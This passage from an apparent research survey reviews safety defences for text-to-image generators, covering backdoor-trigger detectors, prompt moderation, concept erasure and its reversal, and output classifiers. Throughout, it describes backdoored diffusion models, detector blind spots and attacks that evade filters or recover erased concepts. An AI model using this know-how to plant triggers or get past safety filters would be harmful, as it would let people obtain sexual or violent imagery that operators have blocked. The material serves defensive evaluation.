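If neither half matches at some stage, the software treats the prompt as a false alarm. The search achieved an F1 score of 86.4%, but took about 39 seconds per prompt, so it is practical only for prompts that a faster test has already flagged. A trigger of two or more words could also be split between the halves, and the software would then dismiss a real attack because neither half contains a working trigger. Once the developer knows the trigger, editing the model can neutralise it. The better of two editing methods cut the attack success rate from 97% to 1%.

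### Newer triggers and newer detectors

T2IShield relies on backdoors making a model's attention maps converge, which not every backdoor does. *PEPPER* (2025) reports that the maps do not converge in models tampered with through EvilEdit or Textual Inversion, a method for teaching a model a new word, so T2IShield is ineffective against those attacks.

A detector can also work without using the model's internals. The one in *UFID* (2024) makes several slightly altered versions of the input, generates a picture from each and measures how similar the pictures are. Clean inputs give varied pictures, while inputs containing a trigger give similar ones. According to *PEPPER*, this works well if the backdoor replaces the whole picture, but less well if it changes only part of it. It also multiplies the computation needed for every request. *BlackMirror* (2026) describes another detector that needs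 no access to the model and looks for differences between the prompt and what the picture shows.

Other researchers have looked for better internal signals. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks how attention changes from step to step, information that is lost in T2IShield's averages. NaviT2I masks one token at a time and measures how much the network's activity changes in the early steps, so it can flag a prompt long before the image is complete.

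Early triggers were often odd characters or rare words, but triggers have become more natural. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, found that existing detectors perform much worse against an attack that builds the trigger into ordinary-looking sentences. Their own detector, SET, disturbs the model's cross-attention and records how the result changes. Cross-attention normally computes softmax(S)V, where S is the table of attention scores between the picture and the prompt, softmax turns those scores into weights that add up to 1, and V holds the information that the words contribute. SET computes softmax(λS)V for several values of λ. Triggered prompts usually produce larger and less regular changes than clean prompts do.

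SET learns what is normal from a small set of clean prompts, so the defender needs no examples of the attack. Li, Li and colleagues report that its AUROC is on average 9.1% higher than the best earlier detector's, with the biggest gains on natural-looking triggers. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random clean one.

NDDL, a detector that Li, Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, also learns only from clean prompts. It summarises the state of the generator at each step and trains a small network to predict the next state. A large prediction error suggests a backdoor. To find the trigger, NDDL replaces each word in turn with several words that carry little meaning and checks whether the error falls. The team tested it against five attacks, and on both newer transformer-based generators and older versions of Stable Diffusion.

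Their mathematics also shows that such a detector might miss a backdoor that shifts the generator's predictions only slightly, just as DisDet missed the specially trained noise trigger. Let η be the largest prediction error on clean prompts at some step, and δ the shift the backdoor causes in the generator's prediction at that step. The error on a triggered prompt is then at least ‖δ‖ − η, so it is certain to exceed every clean error only if ‖δ‖ > 2η.

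SET and NDDL both need access to the model's internals, so customers of a hosted service can't run them. Someone who downloads a model and only wants safe pictures may not need to detect triggers, because small changes to the letters or words of a prompt often stop them from working. *Dynamic Attention Analysis* notes that these changes don't reveal which prompts contained a trigger. *PEPPER* builds on the idea of changing the prompt.

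### From word lists to text embeddings

The simplest check for harmful requests is a list of banned words. It is fast and predictable, but it misses synonyms and blocks innocent uses of the listed words. A general text classifier, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, can recognise many more phrasings. However, companies build these classifiers for all kinds of text, so what they flag as harmful may not match what a particular generator will draw. Latent Guard and GuardT2I are designed to solve this by scoring the vectors (embeddings) that the generator's own text encoder makes from the prompt.

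Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AEIOU*, look one level deeper. A text encoder contains many attention heads, small units that each extract different information from the prompt, and its final output mixes them all together. The team found that some heads separate harmful prompts from harmless ones much more clearly than the final output does. For each head, they calculate the direction that best separates the two groups:

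u = S⁻¹ (μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

The two μ terms are the head's average outputs for harmful and harmless prompts, and S measures how much the outputs vary within each group. For each new prompt, AEIOU measures how far each head's output extends along u, averages the results over all heads, and blocks the prompt if the average is too high.

The team compared AEIOU with eight other detectors on more than 35,000 prompts. About 25,000 were captions of ordinary photographs. The rest were harmful prompts from users, web forums and a captioned image dataset, and prompts from five programs designed to evade filters. The table shows results for five of the detectors. The first two number columns use the threshold that worked best on the training data, and the third shows recall when each detector is allowed to block 1% of harmless prompts.

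| Detector | Recall | Harmless prompts blocked | Recall at 1% blocked | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 29.8% | 0.1% | 49.7% | 1,288 ms |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 47.6% | 1.2% | 43.1% | 923 ms |
| Latent Guard | 50.2% | 14.0% | 16.9% | 168 ms |
| GuardT2I | 71.0% | 7.8% | 34.9% | 352 ms |
| AEIOU | 98.3% | 0.9% | 98.4% | 0.6 ms |

OpenAI's classifier does better than GuardT2I when both block the same share of harmless prompts, although GuardT2I seems far better in the first column. The times for OpenAI and Azure presumably include sending the prompt over the internet.

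AEIOU's lead is probably smaller in practice. Its training prompts were a random sample of the same collection as the test prompts, so the two sets were very similar. The team had also removed every photograph caption that contained a sensitive word, which took out many of the harmless prompts most likely to cause false alarms. Photograph captions also read quite differently from the prompts people write for image generators, so AEIOU may partly have learned to tell the two styles apart. With only 10 training prompts, it caught 92% of the harmful ones, which suggests that the harmful and harmless prompts were easy to separate.

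The other detectors also look worse than they should, because much of the harmful set comes from I2P, the set of inappropriate prompts introduced earlier. OpenAI's classifier flagged only 2% of the milder I2P prompts and 6% of the harsher ones, but it flagged 61% to 82% of the prompts in all but one of the other harmful sets. Many I2P prompts don't produce a harmful picture, so letting some of them through may be right.

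The tests with evasive prompts are stronger evidence for AEIOU. A version trained without any such prompts still caught at least 98% of those from each of the five attack programs. Another test attacked AEIOU directly, using 100 harmful prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4. A program that finds new wordings by trial and error succeeded 46% of the time against a plain check for sensitive words, but never against AEIOU.

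An attacker who knew how AEIOU worked and had a copy of the text encoder did better, succeeding 28% of the time. Against the plain check, the success rate was 75%. This is a realistic threat for generators that use CLIP, because anyone can download CLIP. Wang, Chen and colleagues then added 25 successful evasions to the training data and gave them extra weight, which cut the success rate to 6%. They measured the 6% rate against the same attack, so it doesn't show how AEIOU would handle a new one.

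### Changing the request instead of refusing it

Refusing a prompt frustrates users who meant no harm, and a system can often produce an acceptable picture instead. SAFREE, for example, identifies the directions in the embedding space that correspond to harmful concepts and moves the prompt's embeddings away from them before the image is generated. It needs no extra training.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tried something similar to see what their detector had learned. As they gradually subtracted the harmful direction from a prompt for a nude, the images showed the figure turned away and more covered, and eventually only her head and shoulders. Image quality often suffered, and they advise against using this method to remove concepts. Deleting the most harmful tokens also worked, cutting unsafe pictures from 87 to 5 out of 100, but it removed much of what the user had asked for.

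In *PromptGuard*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add a learned "safety token" to the end of every prompt. They trained it on unsafe pictures paired with edited, safe versions, adjusting only the token so that it steers the generator towards the safe version and away from the unsafe one. They trained separate tokens for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content, then joined them. On average, one classifier classified 5.84% of the resulting pictures as unsafe, and another 6.18%. PromptGuard never refuses a prompt, so its equivalent of over-refusal is an unwanted change to a harmless picture. To limit this, they included harmless prompts in the training.

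A large language model can check the text of a request against a written policy, which a developer can later change without training a new classifier. The model can also rewrite a request that doesn't comply. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes VALOR, a system that combines this approach with simpler checks.

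VALOR first checks the prompt for banned words, then compares its meaning with a set of unsafe phrases. A third check looks for elements that are offensive in combination, such as a solemn place and a sexualised performance. Another looks for negation, because a generator given a statement that naked running is forbidden may draw a naked runner. If any check flags the prompt, a language model rewrites it, using instructions that depend on the type of problem. VALOR also checks the finished picture and, if it fails, tries again with a request for an illustration style.

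Without any defence, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced safe pictures 67.9% of the time on sexual prompts from I2P. This rose to 92.2% with SAFREE, 92.7% with VALOR and 92.9% with RECE, a concept-erasure method. RECE therefore scored slightly higher than VALOR, although Zhao and colleagues describe VALOR as the best of these. VALOR led on prompts from the web forum 4chan, with 99.6% safe pictures against 94.5% for SAFREE. Because VALOR also checks the finished picture, these results don't show the effect of rewriting alone.

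VALOR's pictures also matched the text much better than SAFREE's, scoring 27.7 against 21.7 on a CLIP-based measure. The undefended model scored 26.7, slightly below VALOR. That would be odd if the measure compared each picture with the user's original prompt, so it may have used the rewritten prompts instead.

The checks before rewriting are useful mainly because they leave harmless prompts alone. When the language model rewrote every prompt, 97.3% of the images were safe, about the same as the full system's 96.8%, but every harmless prompt was altered too. The choice of language model also mattered. On prompts with ambiguous intent, a system using a small Qwen model missed about a third of the cases, while one using a Llama model missed at most 2%. The language model added between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt, depending on the models used, which is slow compared with AEIOU but tolerable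 if generation already takes several seconds.

### What a check on the input can't see

A prompt check has to predict whether a prompt will produce an unsafe picture. Some words that are harmless in themselves, including "zombie" and the names of certain performers, tend to produce unsafe pictures because of what the generator has learned to associate with them. Unsafe prompts can also produce safe pictures. About 63% of the prompts in one of VALOR's test sets were unsafe by its rules, yet four undefended generators produced safe pictures at least 85% of the time. A prompt check that blocked all the unsafe prompts would therefore block many that would have produced safe pictures.

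Uploaded photographs cause a different problem, because a request to change the clothes in a picture reads the same whether the photograph shows a shop mannequin or somebody's classmate. The system has to consider the text and the photograph together, and even then it can't determine whether the person agreed to the edit.

Muneer and Woo (2025), in *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web*, trained a classifier that considers both the prompt and the image. It turns each into vectors and uses cross-attention to relate the words to the picture. In editing tools it can run on the uploaded photograph, but with text-to-image models it has to wait for the generated picture. Against an attack that manipulated both text and image, filters that check only one failed 80% to 85% of the time when the attacker had four prompts to try. The joint classifier failed 3.8% of the time. But its training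 data included examples made with the same attack, so an unfamiliar attack might succeed more often.

The tests described above relied mostly on English prompts, so they may miss failures in other languages. For *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation*, Pladet (2024) wrote 500 sexually explicit and 500 violent prompts in both English and Dutch and gave them to two generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5 blocked 58% of the explicit prompts in English but only 11% in Dutch, while DALL·E 3 blocked 95% in English and 94% in Dutch. Stable Diffusion blocked none of the violent prompts in either language.

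The gap for Stable Diffusion is not very alarming, because its built-in filter checks the picture rather than the prompt. A lower blocking rate can mean that the model processed Dutch less well and drew something harmless. Pladet found that less blocking usually did not lead to more unsafe pictures.

The one exception came from explicit prompts that Stable Diffusion had blocked at first and Pladet then padded with innocent detail. Stable Diffusion blocked 75% of the padded prompts in English and 37% in Dutch. A slightly larger share of the Dutch pictures that got through was unsafe, but Pladet's percentages work out at 4 unsafe pictures out of 36 in Dutch and 5 out of 72 in English, which is too few to show a real difference. Dutch is also closely related to English and common on the web, so these results may not apply to languages with much less training data.

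DALL·E 3 probably did equally well in both languages because it translates each prompt into English and then rewrites it with extra detail. A developer who does this can concentrate on one good English check, though that check will miss anything lost in translation. When Pladet scored the prompts with Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic text, the rewritten versions were usually less toxic than the originals, except for Dutch prompts about violence.

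## How far can fine-tuning remove a harmful ability from a model?

Fine-tuning can stop a model from drawing much of the harmful content that ordinary prompts ask for, but it rarely removes the ability completely. A determined search can often find an input that still produces the content, and the fine-tuning methods that best resist such searches tend to make the model worse at drawing other things.

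Developers still use fine-tuning because the alternatives have bigger drawbacks. Retraining Stable Diffusion on filtered data for version 2.0 took 150,000 hours of graphics-card time, whereas fine-tuning a model to erase a concept can take minutes. Users also can't delete a change to the weights the way they can delete a filter.

### How ESD erases a concept

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), and many later methods reuse its training target. ESD needs only the name of the concept, such as "nudity", and no pictures.

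The developer starts with two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. The copy in training begins to draw the concept and stops partway, which gives a noisy latent z. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in z twice, once with the concept's name as the caption and once with an empty caption. The difference between these predictions is the push that the name gives to the picture. ESD trains the other copy to push the opposite way:

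target = Φ₀(z, ∅) − η · [Φ₀(z, c) − Φ₀(z, ∅)]

Here Φ₀ is the frozen network, c denotes the vectors for the concept's name, ∅ is the empty caption, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Training adjusts the edited network Φ to minimise the average of ‖Φ(z, c) − target‖².

This is classifier-free guidance in reverse. For example, if the frozen network predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent with the empty caption and 0.5 with "nudity", the difference is 0.3, so with η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. When a user later types the word, guidance at the usual strength of 7.5 multiplies the reversed difference. The edited model then uses 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, if its prediction for the empty caption hasn't changed, whereas the original would have used 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45.

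Gandikota and colleagues derive the target from a goal about probabilities. They want the new model to draw a picture x with probability

P(x) ∝ P₀(x) / P₀(c | x)^η

so that a picture becomes less likely the more clearly it shows the concept. By Bayes' rule, P₀(c | x) is proportional to P₀(x | c) / P₀(x). A noise prediction is, up to a scaling factor, the slope of a log-probability, so taking logarithms and then slopes on both sides gives the training target.

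The effect depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt acts on the picture. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and barely affects other artists' styles. ESD-u changes the remaining layers and also weakens features of his style in many other artists' work. This wider effect is a fault when erasing a painter's style but useful when removing nudity, which can appear even if the prompt never mentions it.

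On the I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images in which a detector found exposed body parts. Version 2.0, trained on filtered data, produced 417, and version 1.4 fine-tuned with ESD-u produced 134. Later tests contradict Gandikota and colleagues' conclusion that users can't circumvent the erasure even if they have the weights.

### Other ways to change the weights

Closed-form editing replaces training with a single calculation. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, explain that text enters cross-attention through two matrices. One turns each word's vector into a key, which helps determine where in the picture the word acts, and the other turns it into a value, which carries what the word contributes. An editor can choose a new matrix W that treats the unwanted word as the old matrix W₀ treated a harmless one. Kim and Qi give the general form:

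minimise ‖W c_erase − W₀ c_target‖²

The best-known method, UCE, can map "nudity" to an empty string in this way. It adds one penalty for changing how W treats a list of words to preserve, and another for moving W far from W₀. All the terms are squared errors, so the minimum is the solution to a linear equation. If the erased and preserved words have equal weight, it is

W = W₀ (c_target c_eraseᵀ + R + λI)(c_erase c_eraseᵀ + R + λI)⁻¹

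where R is the sum of c cᵀ over the preserved words, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the penalty for moving away from W₀.

Such an edit changes how the model processes particular words, so other inputs may still lead to the concept. RECE calculates an input vector that would still produce the concept after the edit, erases that too, and repeats the process. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) ran RECE for three rounds.

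Adversarial unlearning builds the same contest into training. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a two-stage loop. The attacking stage keeps the weights fixed and searches for an input vector that helps the partly erased model predict the noise added to pictures of the concept. If such a vector exists, the model retains some knowledge of the concept. The erasing stage then keeps the vector fixed and changes the weights so that the vector no longer helps.

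Training a model to resist attacks works well only if the attacks used in training are strong, and strong attacks are slow to run. Yin and colleagues compared an attack that used 100 noise samples with faster ones like those in AdvUnlearn (10 samples) and R.A.C.E. (one). On a standard measure of how well the resulting pictures matched the concept, the attacks scored 26.2, 25.0 and 23.8 respectively. A developer who trains only against the faster attacks may therefore leave the model vulnerable to stronger ones. AdvUnlearn also penalises changes to the model's predictions for a set of harmless prompts. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that AdvUnlearn resists attacks best when it edits the text encoder rather than the diffusion network.

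Preference training doesn't need a named concept. The developer collects pairs of pictures for the same prompt, one acceptable and one unacceptable. Training makes the model better than its original version at predicting the noise in the acceptable picture and worse at predicting it in the other, so it becomes more likely to generate acceptable pictures. In a related approach, the model generates its own pictures, a classifier scores their safety, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise the score. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) describes one such system for sexual content, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses concept erasure itself as the reward. The result depends on the pairs or the classifier, and a model can learn to generate pictures that the classifier wrongly scores as safe.

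### Steering the picture without changing the weights

Safe Latent Diffusion uses nearly the same arithmetic as ESD but applies it each time someone makes a picture. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the general form as

safe prediction = guided prediction − γ · [Φ(z, h) − Φ(z, ∅)]

where h is a description of unwanted content. The factor γ varies across the picture and is above zero only where the picture is heading towards that content. Because the weights stay the same, the developer can change h or γ at any time.

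A single description of all harmful content is imprecise. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) examined how text encoders represent seven kinds of unsafe content. The seven had little in common, and covering them together took about 187 independent directions, compared with about 22 for one kind. Removing that many directions also distorts harmless subjects with similar representations, such as medical emergencies and combat sports. A simple classifier trained to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones wrongly flagged 27% of terms for these similar subjects, but only 3.4% of other harmless terms. Both papers propose steering each prompt, or each region of the picture, towards a specific safe alternative instead.

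It isn't clear how many hosted services use concept erasure. Researchers describe filtered training data, classifiers for several kinds of content, and a language model that restricts or rewrites prompts in DALL·E 3, OpenAI's 2023 generator. None of these is concept erasure, but one older product is weak evidence about services in 2026. A company that controls its own code has less need for erasure, because users can't switch off its filters or guidance.

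### How well erasure holds

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They used 5,637 prompts from four collections and counted how many of the original model's nude, violent or horrific images each method eliminated. They also tested the methods with Ring-A-Bell, a program that generates hostile prompts without access to the model. The last column shows FID, which measures how far a model's pictures for ordinary captions differ from real photographs; lower is better.

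| Method | Unsafe images eliminated, ordinary test | Nude images eliminated, hostile prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 5% | 44% | 17.8 |
| UCE | 26% | 49% | 33.7 |
| MACE | 34% | 92% | 51.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 71% | 92% | 22.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 92% | 94% | 33.4 |

ESD-u's 5% and the 83% reduction in its own paper come from very different tasks. Gandikota and colleagues erased one word, "nudity", and counted exposed body parts. In the ordinary test here, each method had to erase 14 keywords across three themes at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that ESD's settings need tuning for each concept. ESD-u did much better in their hostile test, which used versions made for one theme at a time. A company's content policy is more like the 14 keywords than the single word, so results for one concept probably overstate what erasure can do for a whole policy.

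Horror was harder to erase than nudity or violence. It depends on mood and symbolism as much as on visible things, so there may be no single feature for an edit to remove.

Chen and colleagues describe AdvUnlearn as the most robust method, although the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion scored slightly higher in their hostile test. AdvUnlearn is still the better choice for a model with public weights, because its protection is in the weights.

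MACE's 92% could partly come from bad pictures rather than from a model that has learned to leave out one thing. MACE had by far the worst image quality, and its pictures matched their captions much less well than the other methods' did. Kil and colleagues found that common yes-or-no detectors often classify a picture that has collapsed into noise as safe.

### Is the concept gone, or only harder to reach?

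After churches are erased from a model, it may draw a field when someone asks for a church. It may have lost the ability to draw churches, or the word "church" may just no longer make it draw one. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call the first destruction and the second avoidance. To try to tell them apart, they erased ten objects and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then tried several ways of getting them back.

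They also tested three harsher methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept. The task-vector method fine-tunes the model to draw the concept better, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. STEREO searches for inputs that revive the concept and fine-tunes the model to resist them.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. Textual Inversion searches freely for an input vector that produces the concept, and UnlearnDiffAtk searches for a hostile prompt that does so. In the fourth test, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the model with the concept erased finished the picture. The last column shows how often the model drew unrelated things correctly.

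| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual Inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Finishing a picture | Unrelated things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
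| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts, but the other tests reveal differences. UCE and both versions of ESD seem mostly to make the model avoid the concept, while gradient ascent comes closest to destroying it. Testing with one kind of attack isn't enough. RECE, for example, withstood most hostile prompts but failed more than half the time against Textual Inversion.

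The images that replaced the erased concept also fit this division. As erasure got stronger, gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to produce one consistent substitute, as if generation were still guided towards the concept but ended at its nearest neighbour. ESD's substitutes varied more, much like the images a model generates without a caption. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this test can mislead, since avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes.

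UCE and ESD probably leave a lot of usable knowledge in the model. Some erased concepts might have returned because the tests supplied hints. Textual Inversion can teach a model new words, so it could be assembling a church from walls, towers and windows, and a half-finished picture already contains part of the answer. But the same tests rarely revived anything after gradient ascent, so the hints alone weren't enough.

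Evidence that a concept is gone is weaker, because a test can only show that one search failed to find it. Lu and colleagues found cases in which Textual Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk both failed to recover a church, but adding extra random noise during generation brought it back, even after erasure with STEREO or gradient ascent. They didn't test nudity or violence, which could be harder to remove because they overlap with so much of what a model needs to generate bodies.

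For a hosted service, making a concept hard to reach may be good enough, since users can usually supply only words and pictures. If the weights are public, a user can search directly for input vectors that produce the concept or, as *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) warns, bring suppressed content back by training the model further.

### What happens to harmless pictures

The two most destructive approaches in the table, gradient ascent and STEREO, drew unrelated things correctly only about half the time, compared with 75% for UCE. Other experiments show a similar trade-off. When Gandikota and colleagues raised ESD's strength, η, from 1 to 3, the share of nudity it removed rose from 83% to 88%, and the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects, such as golf balls and parachutes, rose from 7% to 14%. Raising η to 10 increased the share of nudity removed only to 92%, but increased the loss of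 accuracy to 34%.

Whole objects were harder to remove cleanly than nudity. ESD-u models, each erasing one of ten objects, cut recognition of the erased object from 78% to 13% on average, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78% to 63%. Erasing the French horn worked almost perfectly but did the most damage to the other objects, whose recognition fell from 76% to 49%. Erasing the church mostly failed. The model often removed the crosses but left the building, and a classifier still recognised a church 54% of the time.

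Average quality scores can miss this kind of damage, as they did when Creţu and colleagues filtered children out of training data. In the ESD paper, the weakest erasure improved FID from 14.5 to 13.7, even though it made the model worse at drawing objects. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that FID improved because the comparison photographs contain no nudity, so images from a model that avoids nudity resemble them more closely.

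Erasure can also damage parts of the picture close to the erased concept. Chen and colleagues checked whether nudity erasure removed genitals, breasts and buttocks more than feet, armpits and bellies. One method, SalUn, removed the harmless body parts at a rate 6 percentage points higher than the sexual ones. SalUn trains the model on unsafe pictures, and the model seems to have associated the whole body with nudity. A medical illustrator or swimwear designer would notice this long before it affected an average over 10,000 captions.

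### Why faster models are harder to fix

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that takes about 50 steps to make a picture. Many newer models take one to four. Developers make them by distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce in a few steps what a "teacher" model does in many.

In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) tested whether erasure survives this change. They applied several erasure methods to two teachers, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX Dev, and to a fast student of each. For 1,000 sexually explicit prompts, the table shows the share of images in which a detector found nudity.

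| Defence | SD 3.5 teacher | SD 3.5 student | FLUX teacher | FLUX student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% |
| DICE | not tested | 3.2% | not tested | 5.3% |

The students were less safe than their teachers before any erasure, and every older method left more nudity in the student than in the teacher. EraseAnything, designed for models like FLUX, had almost no effect on the Stable Diffusion student. Using fewer steps weakened protection even without distillation. When the FLUX teacher with EraseAnything took 16 steps instead of 50, its rate rose from 8.2% to 10.0%.

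Speed and erasure don't seem to conflict directly. Ziv and Sharif compared the weight changes each goal required and found them almost unrelated. The problem is probably the signal ESD uses, which is the difference between predictions with and without the concept's name. Many students have guidance built into their weights, so their prediction with a caption already includes the exaggeration that guidance would normally add, and the difference no longer isolates the concept. The Stable Diffusion student's signal had a similarity of only 0.30 to its teacher's, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The student was also about twice as sensitive to small changes in its weights, so an edit could easily disturb something else.

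Their own method, DICE, keeps ESD's target but trains at all noise levels equally, because the signal is most distorted when the picture is nearly pure noise. It also reduces the model's attention to the concept's name and penalises drift from the student's original predictions. It cut nudity from 32.3% to 3.2% in the Stable Diffusion student, while a score based on human preferences for ordinary pictures fell only from 0.287 to 0.283.

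These percentages depend heavily on the detector. A second one, the safety checker from early versions of Stable Diffusion, flagged 43% of the same student's images after DICE, down from 66%. DICE reduced the share of flagged images under both detectors, but the share that remained was very different. Determined attackers also got past DICE much more often than ordinary users did. UnlearnDiffAtk, which had access to the weights in this test, succeeded on 27% to 50% of prompts across three fast models with DICE, compared with 88% to 94% without it.

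### Offensive words inside pictures

Older generators could barely spell, but current ones can put readable text on a sign or a T-shirt, including slurs and sexual insults. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, built a benchmark called ToxicBench to test whether existing defences prevent this. They combined 218 prompt templates, such as an animal holding a sign, with 437 offensive words. They set aside 100 of the words for testing, which gave 21,800 test prompts. Software then read the text in each generated picture and compared it with the requested word.

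Defences that work on visual content largely failed on offensive words drawn in images. Safe-CLIP retrains the text encoder to treat unsafe prompts like safe ones. On Stable Diffusion 3, it lowered the accuracy of offensive words from 93 to 60 on a 100-point scale, but it also lowered the accuracy of harmless words from 90 to 66. AURA, which weakens the neurons most active for toxic language, lowered accuracy from 93 to 56 for offensive words and from 90 to 58 for harmless ones. In effect, both made the model worse at spelling, which is perhaps unsurprising, since a model draws an insult with the same letters as any other word, and an edit aimed at scenes or bodies doesn't affect those letters.

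ESD's result is uninformative because Kumar and colleagues could run the method only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which spelled even harmless words poorly before the edit, scoring about 33. Ziv and Sharif have since adapted ESD to newer models that can spell, so a proper test is now possible.

Kumar and colleagues also trained a text encoder to treat each offensive word as a harmless one that looks or sounds similar. They report that this reduced the model's ability to write offensive words more than twice as much as its ability to write harmless ones. This holds on a measure they introduced, which counts the letters that differ between the requested word and its closest match anywhere in the picture. The count rose by 2.05 for offensive words and 0.75 for harmless ones. On the 100-point accuracy scale, however, the score fell by 30 points for harmless words and only about 23 for offensive ones.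 The method also applies only to generators that use a CLIP text encoder, which excludes newer autoregressive models such as Infinity that also drew offensive words.

Checking the words separately is also unreliable. Some phrases are offensive only in certain contexts, and "yellow fever" on a hospital sign is just the name of a disease. Reading the text from the finished picture and running it through a toxicity classifier caught 91% of the offensive examples from FLUX, but only 50% from SDXL, an older version of Stable Diffusion. SDXL makes more spelling mistakes, and the software can miss a misspelled slur that a person would still recognise.

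## How many harmful images does a check on the finished picture catch?

In a detailed test from October 2026, no off-the-shelf image check caught more than 71% of the harmful pictures in any category, and some caught almost no hateful images or stereotypes. These figures depend heavily on the cut-off score for flagging a picture. A lower cut-off would have caught more sexual images but also caused more false alarms, which quickly outnumber correct flags when harmful pictures are rare.

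Hosted services often check the finished picture as a last step. ChatGPT's image tool analyses each generated picture before the user sees it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*.

### How the checks work

The checker that ships with Stable Diffusion compares each picture with a fixed list of concepts. For each concept, it stores a CLIP vector and a cut-off. It measures the similarity between the picture's CLIP vector and each stored vector in the same way as LAION's caption filter. It blocks the picture if any score exceeds that concept's cut-off. If a concept's cut-off were 0.20, the checker would black out a picture that scored 0.23.

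This kind of check can only detect what is on its list. Stable Diffusion's list is about sexual content, which explains why the checker blocked none of Pladet's violent prompts. It is harder to find out which images the checker classifies as sexual. The *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* from CompVis, the research group that helped create Stable Diffusion, describes a CLIP-based tool for identifying "NSFW" (not safe for work) images, but many of the card's entries read only "More information needed". In Ziv and Sharif's experiments, the checker flagged far more pictures than a nudity detector did.

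A trained classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a typical design from a company that sells moderation software. The system converts the picture into an embedding, deletes the original, and passes the embedding to a classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class. In the simplest version of such a classifier,

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · u + b))

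Here u is the embedding. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until harmful examples score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. If the rules change, the developer usually has to collect new labelled pictures and retrain the classifier.

Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can avoid that step, as can the language models that check prompts. The developer gives the model a written policy and a picture and asks whether the picture breaks the policy. The probability the model assigns to "yes" can serve as the score. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes a text-only model that also applies a developer's written policy, and that writes out its reasoning so developers can see how it reached a decision. Google's ShieldGemma takes a similar approach to images, but without the written reasoning.

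### Three tools and 1,500 labelled pictures

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, tested ShieldGemma, OpenAI's Moderation API and Amazon's Rekognition on generated pictures. They used a language model to turn captions of news photographs into sexual, violent, hateful, stereotyping and self-harm prompts. They then gave the original captions and the harmful prompts to five generators with public weights. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev were standard models. AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL were community versions of older Stable Diffusion models, advertised as able to draw explicit content. The team switched off the generators' own image checkers.

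Eight people rated 1,500 of the pictures, about 50 from each generator for each kind of prompt and for the original captions. At least four of them rated each picture, using a scale of safe, mild, moderate or extreme for every kind of harm. The team averaged the ratings and counted mild or above as harmful.

Prompts for gore produced violent pictures 89.2% of the time, but the rate was only 47.6% for sexual content, 46.0% for hate, 43.6% for stereotypes and 34.5% for self-harm. A check on the finished picture therefore has to be measured against the raters' labels rather than the prompts.

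The table shows how each tool performed at a cut-off of 0.5. An AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.5 is no better than guessing.
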